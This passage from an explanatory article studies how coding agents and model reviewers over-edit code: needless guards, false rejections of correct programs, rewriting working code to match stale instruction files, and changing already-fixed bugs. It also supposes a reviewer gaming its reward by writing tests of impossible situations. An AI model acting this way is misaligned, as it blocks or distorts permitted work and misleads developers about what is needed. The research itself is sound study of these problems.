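Suppose a check has a 30% chance of being needed, and the tests still pass after it is deleted. If the tests would catch the absence of a needed check 90% of the time, the chance that this one is needed falls to 4%. If they would catch it 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%, and if they never exercise the check, it stays at 30%. If a missing check does 10 times as much harm as a needless one, deleting the check makes sense only when the chance that it is needed is below 9%. The tests would therefore have to catch its absence at least 77% of the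 time. Few project teams know this rate for any particular check, and it is probably low for rare failures.

Sometimes no existing test can show that a wider change is worth having. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project in which a developer's change and an agent's narrower fix both passed the tests for one task and then for the next. When later code relied on something the developer had changed for the whole module, the version built on the agent's fix failed.

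### Pruning and self-audit

Goel and colleagues measured the cost of deleting code this way. They pruned patches using only tests that the agent could see, then ran the hidden benchmark tests. They also tried a *self-audit*, in which a model had to justify every block of its own patch and drop those it couldn't justify. (In a few cases, a related model did the audit.)

| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found | Patches that still worked |
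|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |

A block counts as needed here if the hidden tests fail without it or if it does something the developer's patch also does. Most of the wrongly pruned blocks did something that no visible test exercised. Pruning was impossible for 4,227 of the 6,724 patches, because 3,777 came from sessions with no test command that the researchers could run on its own and another 450 failed a check of whether the tests passed reliably.

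These precision figures are too low for automatic deletion. If losing a needed block does as much harm as keeping a surplus one, more than half of the deleted blocks must be surplus for the deletions to do more good than harm. Pruning didn't reach that level. If losing a needed block does ten times as much harm, the required share is 10/11, or 91%, and the self-audit also falls well short. The requirement is probably lower for many of these blocks, since some only match a choice the developer happened to make. Showing the blocks to a reviewer as candidates for removal would still be safer than deleting them.

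The self-audit used information that the tests lacked. Among blocks that the hidden tests didn't need, models dropped 40.5% of those that made a change the developer's patch didn't, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behavior. Models can apparently tell, to some extent, which untested behavior somebody would want. Goel and colleagues tried pruning and self-audit separately. Removing only the blocks that both methods select might be more precise, but it would find fewer unnecessary blocks.

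### A model trained to shorten patches

A *refiner* is a model that rewrites a finished patch to make it more concise. Luo and colleagues trained one on 5,540 examples from three sources. In 1,227 of them, two solutions to a small problem both worked, but one kept more of the original code. Another 533 paired a bug fix with the original commit, which also contained other work. The remaining 3,780 came from SWE-bench's training data. For most of these, a language model wrote a bloated version of a developer's concise patch, for instance by adding case-by-case checks or catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its cause. The researchers also included 328 patches that needed no shortening, to teach the refiner to leave some patches unchanged.

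The refiner, based on Qwen3.5-27B, first learned to reproduce the concise patches along with explanations of how to get there. It then trained on pairs of patches, learning to prefer the developer's version to longer ones that it had written itself. The table shows how many of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each system solved, and how many more lines its patches changed than the developers' did:

| System | Solved before refining | Solved, first stage only | Solved, both stages | Extra lines before → after both stages |
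|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 255 | 258 | +18% → −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 273 | 357 | +691% → +25% |
| Moatless | 354 | 280 | 350 | +133% → +5% |
| OpenHands | 359 | 295 | 363 | +127% → −3% |

After the first training stage alone, the refiner cut too much and broke many fixes. Luo and colleagues think the second stage taught it to cut less by showing it examples of excessive cutting. But they describe the rejected patches in that stage as longer than the developers' versions. The refiner may instead have learned to prefer patches that work, because the developers' patches always worked.

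The totals in the table don't show how many working patches were broken. Across the four systems, the fully trained refiner broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. A team that used it only to tidy up working patches would get the breakage without the repairs. Luo and colleagues also ran a version that used the benchmark's tests to decide whether to keep each refined patch. It solved 23 to 42 more tasks per system, but outside a benchmark those tests aren't available when the agent finishes.

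The refiner may also delete useful tests. SWE-bench stores developers' test changes separately from their fixes, so the patches the refiner learned to imitate contained no tests. But it can also simplify code. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a single loop that did the same thing.

### Running the fix that a reviewer proposes

A tool can also test a reviewer's complaint before the agent acts on it. Jin and Chen built a filter that starts working when a model reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o derives from the written requirement:

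| Original program | Reviewer's version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the reviewer again, up to twice |

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model. The MBPP result is less certain because Farrag later found that the checks published with those programs never ran. Newer reviewers make far fewer false rejections without the filter, so it can improve their results less.

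When the filter overrules the reviewer, the original program has always passed the tests, so a team with good tests might get much of the benefit by running them and ignoring the reviewer's version. Comparing the two versions is most useful for complaints that ask for needless guards. Suppose a reviewer rejects the greeting function because it doesn't check for a missing user. The corrected version behaves the same for every real visitor, so the filter accepts the original. But if GPT-4o writes a test that calls the function with no user, the original crashes, the corrected version passes, and the filter upholds the unjustified complaint. The filter still depends on somebody knowing which inputs the program can receive.

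### When an instruction is enough

Instructions take much less work than removal tests or extra training. Zhu and colleagues asked models to repair single functions, with or without the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Over 50 combinations of model and settings, the clause reduced average excess editing from 0.195 to 0.131 and lowered added complexity by 26.6%. It also raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points.

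The evidence from whole projects is less encouraging but also weaker. Luo and colleagues found that repair systems instructed to keep patches minimal changed on average 209% more lines than developers did, while systems without that instruction changed 191% more. Different teams built these systems, and nobody tested the same system with and without the instruction. Some teams may have included it because their agents wrote too much.

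A more specific instruction worked well in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, which can fall out of date as the code changes. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that instructed agents to follow the existing code eliminated the rewriting. That sentence settled the conflict between the file and the code, whereas "keep the patch minimal" leaves the agent to decide what the task needs.

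Agents also change correct code less often when told that it may need no change. Doug Seven, in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), reported that such an instruction raised how often GPT-5.4 mini left code that was already fixed alone from 24% to 77%. Those numbers come from an early version of an ETH Zurich study. The later paper, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), reports a smaller effect on a different set of tasks.

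Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developer's fix. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could still edit tests and documentation. These are the shares of tasks on which two models did so:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
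| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the prompt also allowed them to do nothing. Extra reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

Another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the conclusion that the models already had the ability and the usual instructions were at fault. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a wrong or incomplete fix to the code in 150 tasks. The prompt that allowed abstaining raised the share of these tasks on which the model wrongly changed nothing from 70.7% to 81.3% for Sonnet and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both models left the code alone about as often when it was broken as when it was correct. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the instruction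 seems to have made the agents more passive without making them better at telling whether a fix was complete. It didn't make them worse at fixing bugs that nobody had tried to fix yet.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents act too readily because most of their training tasks require a change. On such tasks, an empty patch never earns a reward. The experiment didn't train any models, so this remains a guess, but developers could test it by mixing already-fixed bugs into the training data. They would also need to include partly fixed bugs, or the agents could just learn to leave code unchanged more often.

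### Evidence for "add this" and "remove this"

Removal tests could also label reviewers' comments for training. "Add a check" and "remove this check" call for the same comparison, between a program with the check and one without it. Someone has to look for an input that the program can really receive and on which the two versions behave differently. Here is how that might work for the greeting website:

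| Reviewer's comment | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Add a check for a blank nickname on the page." | The page crashes for a member with no nickname, and the check prevents it | Justified |
| "Add a check for a missing user." | The login code always supplies a user | Unjustified |
| "Remove the check for a missing user." | The login code always supplies a user, and all tests pass without the check | Justified |
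| "Remove the nickname check from emails." | All tests pass, but a new test shows that emails crash without it | Unjustified |

A reviewer that earned points for justified comments and lost them for unjustified ones would have reason to investigate whether a guard is needed before asking for it, and to point out guards that are unnecessary.

A missing check is easier to prove than a needless one, so if developers demanded proof for every comment asking to add or remove a check, they would accept many more additions than removals, and agents would keep adding checks. For undecided cases, it would be fairer to use the formula above to estimate the chance that the check is needed, then compare it with the threshold for that program. The estimate will often be rough, but developers could improve it by deliberately removing checks they know to be necessary and counting how often the tests fail.

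A reviewer could also learn to manufacture evidence with tests of situations that can't occur. For example, calling the greeting function directly with no user will always crash it, but no visitor can trigger that call. Tests that support a comment should therefore start where real input enters the program, such as a page request.

Goel and colleagues propose the simpler step of deleting unneeded blocks from successful patches before training agents to imitate them. They haven't tried it, and pruning with tests alone could teach agents to leave out useful code that the tests don't cover. Based on the benchmark's tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in developers' patches appeared unneeded. That figure fell to 3% when the researchers also compared what the program did with and without each block, though this comparison favors developers' code.

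Nobody seems to have trained a reviewer to justify both additions and removals, or trained an agent on such a reviewer's comments. Testing time would vary widely. TRIM needed up to 16 test runs for a single Linux patch, or about eight hours at half an hour each, while a small Python project might need a few seconds. Before training anything, developers could try the labels on the paired ParanoiaEval tasks, where a single known fact determines whether a precaution is needed. If the labels were often wrong there, training on them would only teach agents new mistakes.
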